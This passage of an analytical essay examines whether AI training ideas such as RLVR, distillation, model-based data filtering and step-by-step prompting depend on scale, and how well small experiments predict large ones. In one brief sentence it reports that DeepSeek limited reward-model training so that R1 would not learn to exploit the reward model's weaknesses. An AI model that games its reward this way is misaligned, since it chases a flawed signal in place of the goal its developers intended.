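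But "unsolvable" here can only mean unsolved in a limited number of attempts. A model that solves a problem 0.1 per cent of the time will fail all 256 of 256 attempts about 77 per cent of the time. If RLVR later makes that problem easy, it has started from a rare success. Some such successes must have occurred during training on the hardest problems, because otherwise there would have been no reward to learn from.

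Studies of the models' internal activity have not settled whether RLVR builds new reasoning behaviour. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features whose measured link to reasoning is near zero early in training and clearly positive at the end. The paper presents this as evidence that it does, but the link may have existed from the start and been too weak to detect.

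On the other side, Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted mistakes in worked problems and trained simple classifiers to detect them from a model's internal activity. The classifiers worked about equally well at all 13 stages of RLVR they examined, so the model had not formed a clearer internal picture of mistakes. The clearest internal change was at the token where the model gives its final answer. Yet the model's pass@256 rose from 94.5 to 96.9 per cent, whereas the Qwen model's fell. Bangera and Gupta say this proves that the knowledge was already there, but only the high starting figure supports sharpening, not the increase. Pass@1 also rose only from 58.0 to 61.3 per cent, so there was little improvement to explain.

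Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), RLVR makes a model better at steps it can already perform, and this brings longer solutions within reach. If training raised a model's accuracy on each step from 60 to 90 per cent, its chance of completing a 20-step solution would rise from about 1 in 27,000 to 12 per cent. Given 256 attempts, the model would have less than a 1 per cent chance of finding a solution before training, but would almost certainly find one afterwards. Solving the whole problem could therefore be counted as a new ability, even though training only improved the model's accuracy on steps it could already perform.

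This explanation fits the evidence best. It implies that RLVR depends on the base model, but not that the base model's pass@256 is a hard ceiling. A base model that performs individual steps reliably is close to solving many longer problems, and training can improve it enough to solve them. A model that gets most steps wrong needs much more improvement and has few successes to learn from. Scale, or a substitute for it, must therefore provide the first useful steps, even if RLVR later adds abilities that the base model lacked.

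### Size, compute or data

Later successes on small models show that size is not the essential requirement. In the best-known case, reinforcement learning alone raised the score of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B on the 2024 AIME from 32.9 to 56.4 per cent. DeepSeek had reached only 47.0 per cent when it applied large-scale reinforcement learning to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

MiMo-7B's base model was unusually strong for its size. *MiMo* compares it with three others on the 2024 AIME, with no worked examples in the prompt. The compute figures below are estimates based on published parameter and training-token counts.

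| Base model | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 2024 AIME, single attempt (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 4 × 10²³ | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 7 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 8 × 10²³ | 10.1 |
| MiMo, 7 billion | 1 × 10²⁴ | 32.9 |

If every AIME problem were equally hard for a given model, a group of 16 answers would contain a correct one about 5 per cent of the time for the Llama model and almost always for MiMo-7B. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes the share of useful groups smaller for every model, but the difference between these two is still clear.

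The most likely explanation for that contrast is the text used in pretraining. Xiaomi raised the share of mathematics and code to about 70 per cent in the second stage of MiMo-7B's pretraining. It also added large amounts of reasoning written by more advanced models, some of it as direct answers to mathematics and programming problems. The "pure" reinforcement learning therefore started from a model already trained on many examples of the behaviour it was meant to develop. Compute can't explain the contrast, since MiMo-7B used only about one and a half times as much as the Llama model. General mathematical knowledge doesn't explain it either, since the Qwen base model scored higher than MiMo-7B on GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt (80.2 against 75.2 per cent).

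MiMo-7B is a small model, but training it took more than three times as much compute as training GPT-3. Earlier reasoning models generated part of its training text, so nobody could have built it the same way before those models appeared.

DeepSeek tested whether a small model could succeed without that help. It chose Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics that Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 training steps, the model scored 22.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME. Alibaba's fine-tuned version of the same model scored 7.9 per cent, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3 per cent. So 7 billion parameters can be enough, even though DeepSeek's first model of that size failed.

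Qwen2-Math-7B was trained on nearly 8 trillion tokens in total, including a large mathematical collection generated with the help of other Qwen models. By the usual estimate, its training took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, about the same as GPT-3's. That much compute can therefore produce a base model that benefits from RLVR if the training text is suitable. GPT-3 itself might not have benefited, because OpenAI trained it on far less text, hardly any of which was worked mathematics.

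Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, later trained an even smaller model, a Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion parameters, to search Wikipedia for answers that often require linking several facts. Before training, it gave exactly the right answer to 9.2 per cent of questions, averaged over seven test sets. After 180 training steps, the average was 27 to 31 per cent, depending on the reward, and the best longer run reached 35.2 per cent. Renting the computers for a full run cost $120 to $140.

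The starting model was again one that Alibaba had already post-trained, rather than a raw base model. Jayadas and colleagues had also raised its initial accuracy about elevenfold with a better prompt. The task was relatively easy too, because the model could find facts in the retrieved pages instead of having to know them.

Even so, a shortage of successes may have slowed learning. The model wrote only five answers to each question. Early in training, fewer than 5 per cent of its answers were exactly right, so at most about a fifth of these groups of five can have contained a correct answer. At 180 steps, an all-or-nothing reward gave the worst result in all three repetitions, averaging 27.1 per cent, against 30.5 and 30.7 for two rewards that gave partial credit for overlapping words. The researchers suspect that too many groups scored all zeros, but they did not record how much the rewards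 varied within each group. One of the all-or-nothing runs later recovered to 31.8 per cent, so it may only have started slowly.

RLVR needs a model that sometimes solves the problems in its training set, using methods that can improve with practice. A larger model is one way to meet that condition, and in 2022 it was the obvious one. Developers can also use more training text, choose better text, set easier problems or give partial credit. Most of these options cost far less than a larger model, but developers have to know what to look for, and the most effective text for MiMo-7B came from models that could already reason.

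## Ideas that need the outputs of a large model

Xiaomi trained MiMo-7B partly on text written by stronger reasoning models, and many developers of small models now do something similar. A large model can write the answers that a small one learns from, choose the web pages it trains on, or grade its attempts during reinforcement learning. The FLOP count of the small run excludes the compute used for this, so a method can seem to need no scale when it relies on somebody else's expensive model.

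### How a large model chooses text

FineWeb-Edu is a popular collection of web text for training small models. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), who built it at the AI company Hugging Face, describe the process in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They started with FineWeb, 15 trillion tokens of web pages that they had cleaned with fixed rules, such as dropping pages on which few lines end in punctuation. Then they took three more steps:

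1. They had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour highly technical pages.
2. They trained a small classifier to predict those ratings. An existing embedding model turned each page into a list of numbers, and the team fitted only a linear formula on top of it.
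3. They ran the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens and kept the pages that scored 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

To test the result, the team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from each version. FineWeb-Edu raised the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, from 33 to 37 per cent, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 per cent. But Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, an online report on the same work, mentions a slight drop on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

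Using the large model to rate pages took far less compute than pretraining it. Pretraining took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual estimate, 20 times as much as GPT-3. Rating all the pages took about a hundred-thousandth of that, assuming 1,000 tokens for each page and its prompt. Running the classifier took 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, or about $18,000 at $3 an hour.

People could have supplied the ratings instead. At a minute a page and $20 an hour, rating 460,000 pages would take about 7,700 hours and cost roughly $150,000, which a large laboratory could have paid in 2019. OpenAI had used a cruder human rating for GPT-2, which it trained on pages linked from Reddit posts with enough votes. DCLM, a rival to FineWeb-Edu, combines human and model judgments. According to *SmolLM2* (2025), DCLM's classifier was trained on instructions and answers, most of them written by GPT-4, and on popular posts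 from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did better on educational tests, and those trained on DCLM did better on two tests of common sense.

Large models made this kind of selection cheap and convenient, but it could have been done without them. For a laboratory in 2019, knowing what to ask its raters would probably have been a bigger obstacle than the cost.

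### Learning from a stronger model's answers

It is hard to get people to write good examples of reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, observes that human solutions often leave out the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn. R1 writes these steps out at length. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 examples, including 600,000 reasoning examples that R1 had generated.

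One of these was Qwen2.5-32B, the 32-billion-parameter model on which DeepSeek had also tried reinforcement learning alone. The table includes two results that a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University obtained with the same base model.

| Training method | 2024 AIME (% correct) |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO, ByteDance and Tsinghua | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning alone, DeepSeek | 47.0 |
| DAPO, ByteDance and Tsinghua | 50 |
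| Distillation from R1, DeepSeek | 72.6 |

Distillation did 25.6 points better than DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, but part of that gap came from the training recipe. In *DAPO* (2025), the ByteDance and Tsinghua team raised its own score from 30 to 50. The largest gain, from 42 to 50, came from replacing problems whose sampled answers were all correct or all wrong, because GRPO learns nothing from them. The team gained another 6 points by ignoring answers that exceeded the length limit instead of marking them wrong. Three smaller changes added the remaining 6.

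DAPO needed half as many training steps as DeepSeek's run, although the step count leaves out the computation used to sample replacement problems. Its score was 3 points above DeepSeek's 47.0, so reinforcement learning could do more with this model than DeepSeek's run did. But 3 points is only about one AIME problem, and distillation still scored nearly 23 points higher than DAPO. DAPO also had some help from a language model, which rewrote problems so that the answers were whole numbers and easy to check.

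A few examples from a strong model can be enough. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to reproduce R1's results. In one attempt, called LIMO, an instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model scored 57.1 per cent after fine-tuning on only 817 solutions. A few people could write that many by hand, but the LIMO team started with tens of millions of problems, used a model to discard the easy ones, and took its solutions from several reasoning models as well as human experts.

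Qwen2.5-32B took about as much compute to pretrain as R1's base model. R1's base model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, so pretraining it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ for Qwen2.5-32B. The comparison therefore shows how useful another model's outputs can be, but not that those outputs must come from a model that took more compute to train.

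In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes proposes distillation as the main reason the cost of running a model of a given quality has fallen about threefold a year. A reader objected that the invention of distillation should have produced a single jump, with no further gains unless the method improved. Byrnes replied that a student of fixed size gets better whenever its teacher does, and the reader largely accepted this. If Byrnes is right, small models will keep improving as long as large ones do, even if nobody finds a better way to train a small model from scratch.

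### Grades from a model

In mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly avoids the need for a large model's outputs, because a program can check the answers and give the reward. But DeepSeek also wanted R1 to be helpful in ordinary conversation, which no simple program can check. It had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers four times each, then trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs with a clear preference. DeepSeek used this kind of reward only in the last 400 steps of training, because with more steps R1 might learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses.

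Models can also help build the checking program. Two programming-contest sites had not published the tests they used to judge solutions, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs that generated new tests. It then discarded the tests that correct solutions failed and selected those that caught incorrect solutions. In mathematics, a fixed rule may reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. Zhang and colleagues report that when one project used GPT-4o-mini as the judge instead of rules, the share of R1's solutions it could keep rose from 25 to 73 per cent.

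### GPT-2 for $73

A small model called nanochat seems to show that scale matters less than it used to. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, compares its cost with GPT-2's in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*. Training GPT-2 in 2019 took OpenAI a week on 32 of Google's TPU chips and cost about $43,000. In January 2026, nanochat beat GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after three hours of training on eight H100s, and that training cost $73.

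That is a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that it might break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from software optimized for particular chips, and 8-fold from better data. By this rough estimate, which he did not check in detail, better data accounts for about a third of the fall on a logarithmic scale.

Karpathy's better data was FineWeb-Edu, so the $73 doesn't include the 6,000 chip-hours of filtering, about 250 times as many as the training run used. It also doesn't include training the model that rated the pages, which took roughly 160,000 times as much compute as training nanochat. Each user's share of this compute is small when it is divided among everyone who uses the dataset, but someone had to do the work before anyone could use it.

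The large model cannot account for all of the 8-fold gain, because FineWeb's fixed rules had already improved the text before Llama rated any pages. Penedo and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu could match the MMLU score of another dataset, Matrix, with almost ten times fewer tokens. But MMLU is one test, and the two datasets differ in more than the large model's ratings, so these results are not enough to calculate the large model's share of the gain.

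Most of the fall in cost does not depend on large-model outputs, even if the whole 8-fold gain does. Without that gain, a run would cost about $580, still about 75 times less than GPT-2. By Byrnes's figures, the newer algorithms and software alone would have cut GPT-2's cost to about $3,400 on the chips and text of 2019. The true saving would have been smaller, since some of the software works only on newer chips.

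Changing the training data can still make a difference after all these improvements. The project's page, *nanochat*, lists the fastest runs. In March 2026, switching to a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA cut the time needed to beat GPT-2's score from 2.76 to 2.02 hours, which brought the cost to about $48. The earlier run had beaten GPT-2's score by slightly more, so the dataset itself probably saved a little less time than these figures suggest.

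### Is most pretraining progress data?

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, tried to measure the contribution of data directly in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests.

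At the largest budget, newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiplied, the total would be 44-fold, but Patel and Han's estimate of the combined gain, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about 15-fold over the six years.

These results are consistent with the earlier finding that the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the progress since 2012. All of Patel and Han's recipes use Transformers, and their experiments are far too small for the Chinchilla correction to matter much. In addition, Gundlach and colleagues measured loss, which better training text may hardly improve even when it raises test scores. Anson Ho of Epoch AI had already suggested that better data might account for most progress in AI software.

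A reader of the essay objected that Patel and Han should have compared the models by loss, a measure of how well they predict text. Patel and Han had avoided loss because the models were trained on different text, and each would have an advantage on text like its own. But benchmark scores also depend on the kind of training text. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes patents, legal opinions and computer code, did much worse than those trained on OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with general multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han accept that tests of programming or problem solving would give very different numbers. They also expect better data to matter less in larger models, as it did in the filtering experiments of Mohri and colleagues.

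The 12-fold gain does not measure dependence on large models, because it also includes wider collection of web pages, better text extraction and better rules. UltraFineWeb trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model, and small experiments can in principle supply the evidence for those predictions.

Patel and Han trained every recipe on every collection of text at a budget of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The sum of a recipe effect and a text effect explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores, so newer recipes seem to help about as much on text from 2019 as on recent text. Each combination had only one run, so individual results are noisy, but the newer recipes don't seem to have needed text that large models had chosen or written.

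### What would have worked in 2019

A small model's success today doesn't show that the same idea would have worked at that size in 2019. Its developers may have used a large model's outputs without meaning to. DeepSeek says it pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry", in successive collections of web pages. Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply.

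The best test would be to train a small model on web pages collected before 2020, which FineWeb includes, and to select those pages by fixed rules or human ratings. People would have to write any worked solutions, and ordinary programs would have to compute the rewards. If step-by-step prompting or reinforcement learning then worked, that idea could have worked at that size without help from large models.

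If it failed, researchers could repeat the experiment with a modern model choosing from the same set of old pages, and then again with model-written solutions added. That would show whether the idea needed better selection or text that people had not written. Patel and Han's experiment partly tests this for pretraining recipes, but not for reasoning methods.

The STaR experiments on GPT-J come closer. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, trained this 6-billion-parameter model on the Pile, a dataset the group assembled in 2020, before model-written text was common on the web. GPT-J took about a twentieth of GPT-3's compute, yet training it on its own solutions more than tripled its score on the GSM8K math benchmark. So a model of this size could already learn something from its own reasoning without a stronger model's outputs, though it remained poor at math.

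## Why small experiments can miss a good idea

An idea that would have worked on 2019 models could still have gone unused if nobody could tell that it worked. People who say an idea "needs scale" may mean that it works only in large models or that researchers can recognise its value only in large experiments, and either claim can be true without the other.

Multi-query attention saves a useful amount of memory only in large models, but a researcher can calculate the saving on paper. Step-by-step prompting needs a capable model, but its benefit on such a model is obvious. In 2022 tests, it tripled the largest GPT-3's score on grade-school mathematics problems, a difference that fifty questions would normally be enough to show. By contrast, a training method that saves 3 per cent of the compute at every size works even in the smallest model, but a researcher may need many runs to detect such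 a small saving.

### How a better method loses a small test

Suppose a researcher compares an old training method with a new one. Let c be the compute used, as a multiple of the budget for a small test, and measure the loss above the floor in units that make the old method's result in that test equal to 1:

- Old method: c^(−0.05)
- New method: 1.03 × c^(−0.06)

In the small test, the new method's loss above the floor is 3 per cent higher than the old method's. The old method could match it with 55 per cent of the compute, so the new one seems to waste nearly half its compute. But the lines cross at c = 1.03^100, or about 19 times the compute of the test. In a run a million times the size of the test, the old method would need about nine times as much compute to match the new one. The exponents in this example differ by 0.01, less than half the measured gap between the LSTM and the Transformer.

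The 3 per cent handicap may come entirely from the choice of settings rather than from the idea. Researchers may have spent years tuning the old method, while the new method's inventor may have used the first settings they tried.

Something similar happens within a single training run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) describes MuonH, a variant of the optimizer Muon that does slightly worse than the usual version at first but overtakes it late in the run, as the learning rate falls. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, MuonH was 20 to 30 per cent faster than AdamW, and its advantage grew with longer training. Wen and colleagues had already found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so someone who compares them halfway through may pick the wrong one.

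### Noise, tuning and weak baselines

Two training runs with the same settings give slightly different results if they start from different random parameters and process the training text in a different order. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) found that the accuracy of a model with 1 billion parameters varied between such runs with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points. With that much noise, a researcher would need about 32 runs of each method for a true gain of 1 point to equal two standard errors. A gain of 10 points would be fairly clear from one run of each.

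Tuning is a bigger problem in small models than in large ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with randomly chosen settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of the settings gave a loss within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Somebody who tries four random settings will therefore miss that range 72 per cent of the time with the smaller model, but only 27 per cent with the larger one.

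The same experiments show how poor tuning can hide a scaling law. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 settings per model size, they could see no law. With 64 settings the law was visible but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. A new idea that gets a handful of attempts on a small model may fail only because none of the settings tried suits it.

A small test can instead make a new idea look far too good if the old method is the badly tuned one. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) tested a change to Muon's weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step. The change reduces the shrinking as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same settings, the change appeared to cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned each version separately, the factor was 1.03. About 90 per cent of the measured improvement in loss had come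 from poor tuning of the old version.

The small remaining gain appeared in all four pairs of runs at the smallest size. It rose from 0.0036 to 0.0051 bits per byte as the model grew from 1.9 million to 15 million active parameters, while the misleading gain from untuned settings shrank. This trend is based on three model sizes, with only one run per setting at the two larger ones. If the trend is real, a researcher who dismissed the idea as a 3 per cent gain would have judged the small test correctly but could still have missed something useful at scale.

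Weak baselines can also lead developers to overlook real gains. If most reported gains disappear after proper tuning, developers have good reason to ignore small ones until somebody demonstrates them in a large model.

### What past discoveries cost

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, chose innovations that developers had actually used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, he added up the compute for all the experiments in the original paper and, where possible, estimated the speed of the hardware. His list gives this distribution:

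| Compute used in the original paper (FLOP) | Innovations |
|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 |
| Below 10²⁰ | 5 |
| 10²⁰ to 10²¹ | 4 |
| 10²¹ to 10²² | 6 |
| 10²² to 10²³ | 5 |
| Above 10²³ | 7 |

Half the innovations used less than 10²¹ FLOP, about 1/300 of the compute for GPT-3. The Transformer used 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla correction used about 10²³, and training a model to predict several tokens at once used the most, 3.85 × 10²³.

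Barnett asked whether governments could slow progress in algorithms by limiting researchers' compute. Limiting each project to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips, would have blocked only about half of the innovations he studied. By his figures, a limit equal to GPT-3's training compute would have blocked just one.

The limits on compute and on hardware would have blocked different sets of ideas. Many of the innovations that used negligible compute are ways of dividing a calculation among many chips. Researchers can test these briefly, without training a whole model, but the tests still require many chips. One such method from 2021 used hardware equivalent to nearly 500 H100s.

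These figures show how much compute researchers used, which may be more or less than a discovery required. They leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the true total was higher. But researchers with less compute would probably have used it more carefully. The count also gives every innovation equal weight, though the Transformer mattered far more than most of the others.

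The survey's main weakness on the question of missed ideas is that its sample contains only successes. An idea that looked useless in a small test, and that nobody tried again, can't appear in Llama 3. The survey is good evidence that small experiments can reveal important ideas, but it can't show how many they miss. Excluding innovations that used negligible compute, the compute behind new innovations also grew about 2.5-fold a year. That could mean that the remaining ideas need larger tests, or only that researchers used the larger computers they had.

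### Can researchers extrapolate instead?

Researchers can test an idea at several sizes instead of judging it at one small size. In the example above, the new method is 3 per cent behind at c = 1, 0.7 per cent behind at c = 10 and 1.6 per cent ahead at c = 100. Someone who ran all three tests could see the trend and predict a larger lead in a full-sized run.

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) asks whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more hardware. One objection is that they would still need "near-frontier" experiments, such as runs that each use 1 per cent of a laboratory's compute, and that fixed hardware allows only a fixed number of those. Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from runs that use ever smaller fractions of the compute. He adds that the largest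 training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years. He sees no sign that progress slowed, as it should have if it depended on those experiments.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls this a fair point but thinks it overlooks how much the meaning of "small" has changed. Josephson, who worked with Sanderson on the attempt to sort ideas by their need for compute, points out that leading laboratories now run "small" experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a vast amount of compute by the standards of a few years ago or of independent researchers. With these mid-sized runs, the laboratories may be able to identify ideas that improve with scale, without constant full-sized runs.

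A rough calculation supports Josephson on the numbers. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40 per cent of their peak speed perform about 2.4 × 10²² FLOP. That is 8 per cent of GPT-3's training compute, and for 25 of Barnett's 36 innovations it is more than the original paper used.

The two positions are compatible because Davidson is talking about an experiment's size relative to the largest runs, and Josephson about its absolute size. In the two-line example, the new method overtakes the old one at a fixed amount of compute, however large anyone else's models are. As laboratories grow, a test above that point takes a smaller share of their budget, but it may still be too expensive for a university.

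However, Davidson's historical argument is weaker than it looks, because growing gains from old ideas such as the Transformer could have kept measured progress fast even while researchers found fewer new ones.

### How well small tests predict large ones

Magnusson and colleagues tested such predictions on the choice of training text. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 collections of text. Then they checked how often the collection that gave better results in small models also did so in the largest ones. With 150-million-parameter models, the match was right for about 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That still leaves about 60 wrong choices among the 300 possible pairs. The largest models used roughly 44 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter ones, and the gap between a laboratory's tests and its largest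 run may be much wider.

None of the eight methods the researchers tried for fitting a scaling law to several model sizes made better choices than ranking the collections at one size with the same compute. A more sensitive measure did help. When the researchers looked at the probabilities the models gave to possible answers instead of counting right answers, small models could predict more than 80 per cent of the choices on five benchmarks, including two of programming, with 0.01 per cent of the compute. This matters most where small models do no better than chance, because scores at that level can't be used to rank the collections. *Signal and Noise* (2025) says this happens on some benchmarks.

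The settings of the small model can matter as much as its size. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 training runs. At ordinary learning rates, small models' rankings of data collections often had almost no correlation with large models' rankings, and sometimes a negative one. With learning rates below 0.0001, agreement improved substantially.

Results for training methods also depend on how far researchers extrapolate. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, the ranking of optimizers was almost identical at 124 million and 210 million parameters, but the larger model was less than twice the size of the smaller one. Lourie and colleagues tried a harder case, whether a Transformer should normalize its numbers before or after each block of processing. Researchers took nearly three years to settle on "before". Lourie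 and colleagues reached the same answer with models of 4 million to 134 million parameters, using about as much compute in total as five runs with 1 billion parameters.

But the researchers already knew the answer, and their curves alone did not settle it. Normalizing afterwards appeared to win at sizes larger than they tested if each design's curve could have its own floor, but normalizing before stayed ahead if both curves had the same floor. The researchers preferred normalizing before, partly because it was ahead at sizes close to those they tested and was easier to tune, and they say that small-scale work "requires judgment".

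In reinforcement learning, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that methods that look better with little compute can be worse with a lot. Their curve for the share of problems solved, R, after compute C is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B),

where R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. A method with a small M can lead early and still lose if its A is low. For example, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

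Khatri and colleagues could often estimate the ceiling early. They fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. But they generally had to leave out the first 1,500 GPU-hours to get stable fits, and their experiments used over 400,000 GPU-hours in total. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) extrapolates across model sizes instead, using models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters to predict results for one with 72 billion. Extrapolation can therefore save a lot of compute, but even the "small" experiments still need a lot of it.

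### DeepSeek's trial run

DeepSeek's reasoning model shows how much the choice of small test can matter. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company first tried its reinforcement learning on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using A100s, an older type of chip. The results were promising enough for it to "confidently scale up" to R1-Zero, a model more than 20 times as large. It trained R1-Zero on 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours and put the cost at $202,000.

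As Davidson would expect, DeepSeek could tell that the method worked without a full-sized run. But the trial was small only compared with such a run. Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B, a model about the size of the one in the trial, took roughly eleven times as much compute as GPT-3. DeepSeek's first attempts, on smaller models, had failed, and a company that stopped there might have concluded that the method was useless. A smaller test could have worked, but only with the right base model, as DeepSeek's later success with a small mathematics model showed.

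### Who could have found these ideas?

Barnett's list suggests that outsiders can find ideas whose value can be shown with little compute. Academic researchers produced 6 of the 18 innovations that used less than 10²¹ FLOP, including AdamW and FlashAttention, but only one of the 18 that used more. Khatri and colleagues likewise say that reliance on large experiments in reinforcement learning "sidelines most of the academic community". But anyone with access to a capable model could try step-by-step prompting.

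A large budget can partly make up for poor judgment about whether an idea works. In its essay on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought suggests that more compute may improve "research taste", the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Its example is a world where nobody had invented the Transformer. By 2026, even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM, because it might still be 100 times as efficient, compared with 1,000 times for a well-built one.

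The two-line example gives the same result on a smaller scale. The new method has a steeper exponent, but at c = 100 it can beat the old one only if poor tuning raises the part of its loss above the floor by less than 4.7 per cent. At a million times the test budget, it can still win if poor tuning raises that part by almost 15 per cent. A researcher who tunes carelessly on a large computer may therefore recognise an idea that a more careful researcher would reject after testing it on a small one.

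Researchers can also use judgment to save compute, for example by choosing a more sensitive measure, but judgment matters most in deciding what to test. Lourie and colleagues estimate that one run with 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs with 34 million, so even a rich laboratory can test only a few of its ideas at large scale.

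## How long ideas waited after suitable models existed

A misleading small test can hide an idea only until somebody has a model that clearly shows its value. For a cheap idea, the waiting time runs from the date of the first model on which it would have worked to the date of its earliest known effective use. Scale cannot explain this wait, so the dates give a direct check on the scale explanation.

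| Idea | Suitable model | Later event | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | GPT-3, May 2020 | Game players' posts, July 2020 | 2 months |
| Step-by-step prompting | GPT-3, May 2020 | Paper by Wei and colleagues, January 2022 | 20 months |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement | GPT-3, May 2020 | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | 52 months |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement | GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI's o1-preview, September 2024 | 18 months |
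| Chinchilla correction | GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's paper, March 2022 | 22 months |

The Chinchilla row is the easiest to interpret. Finding the correction required a large computing budget rather than a finished model, and a company that could afford to train GPT-3 could afford the tests. The mistake roughly tripled the compute GPT-3 needed, so there was good reason to look for it. DeepMind itself trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on only 300 billion tokens before publishing the correction. Even if the wait is counted from the later point when several companies had such budgets, it is still about a year.

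For the other two ideas, the answer changes a great deal with the dates chosen.

### Worked steps in a text adventure

GPT-3 is a reasonable point from which to measure the wait for step-by-step prompting. GPT-2 was far too weak. The largest language model announced between the two, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion parameters, and Wei and colleagues later found that step-by-step prompting had almost no benefit on school mathematics at about that size.

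The best-known measurements, however, come from models later than the GPT-3 of 2020. *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), a survey, repeats one in which asking the model to think step by step raised its score on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further and released in 2022. Records from early users are therefore useful as evidence both that somebody had the idea and that the original model could benefit from it.

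In July 2020, players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, compared results on the forum 4chan. They asked a character in the game to solve a mathematics problem and explain it step by step, and it gave both the steps and the solution. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a summary of an article in The Atlantic, says these players were among the first people in the world to see a chain of thought. One player thought it natural that a program based on human language gave sensible answers only to people who talked to it like a person.

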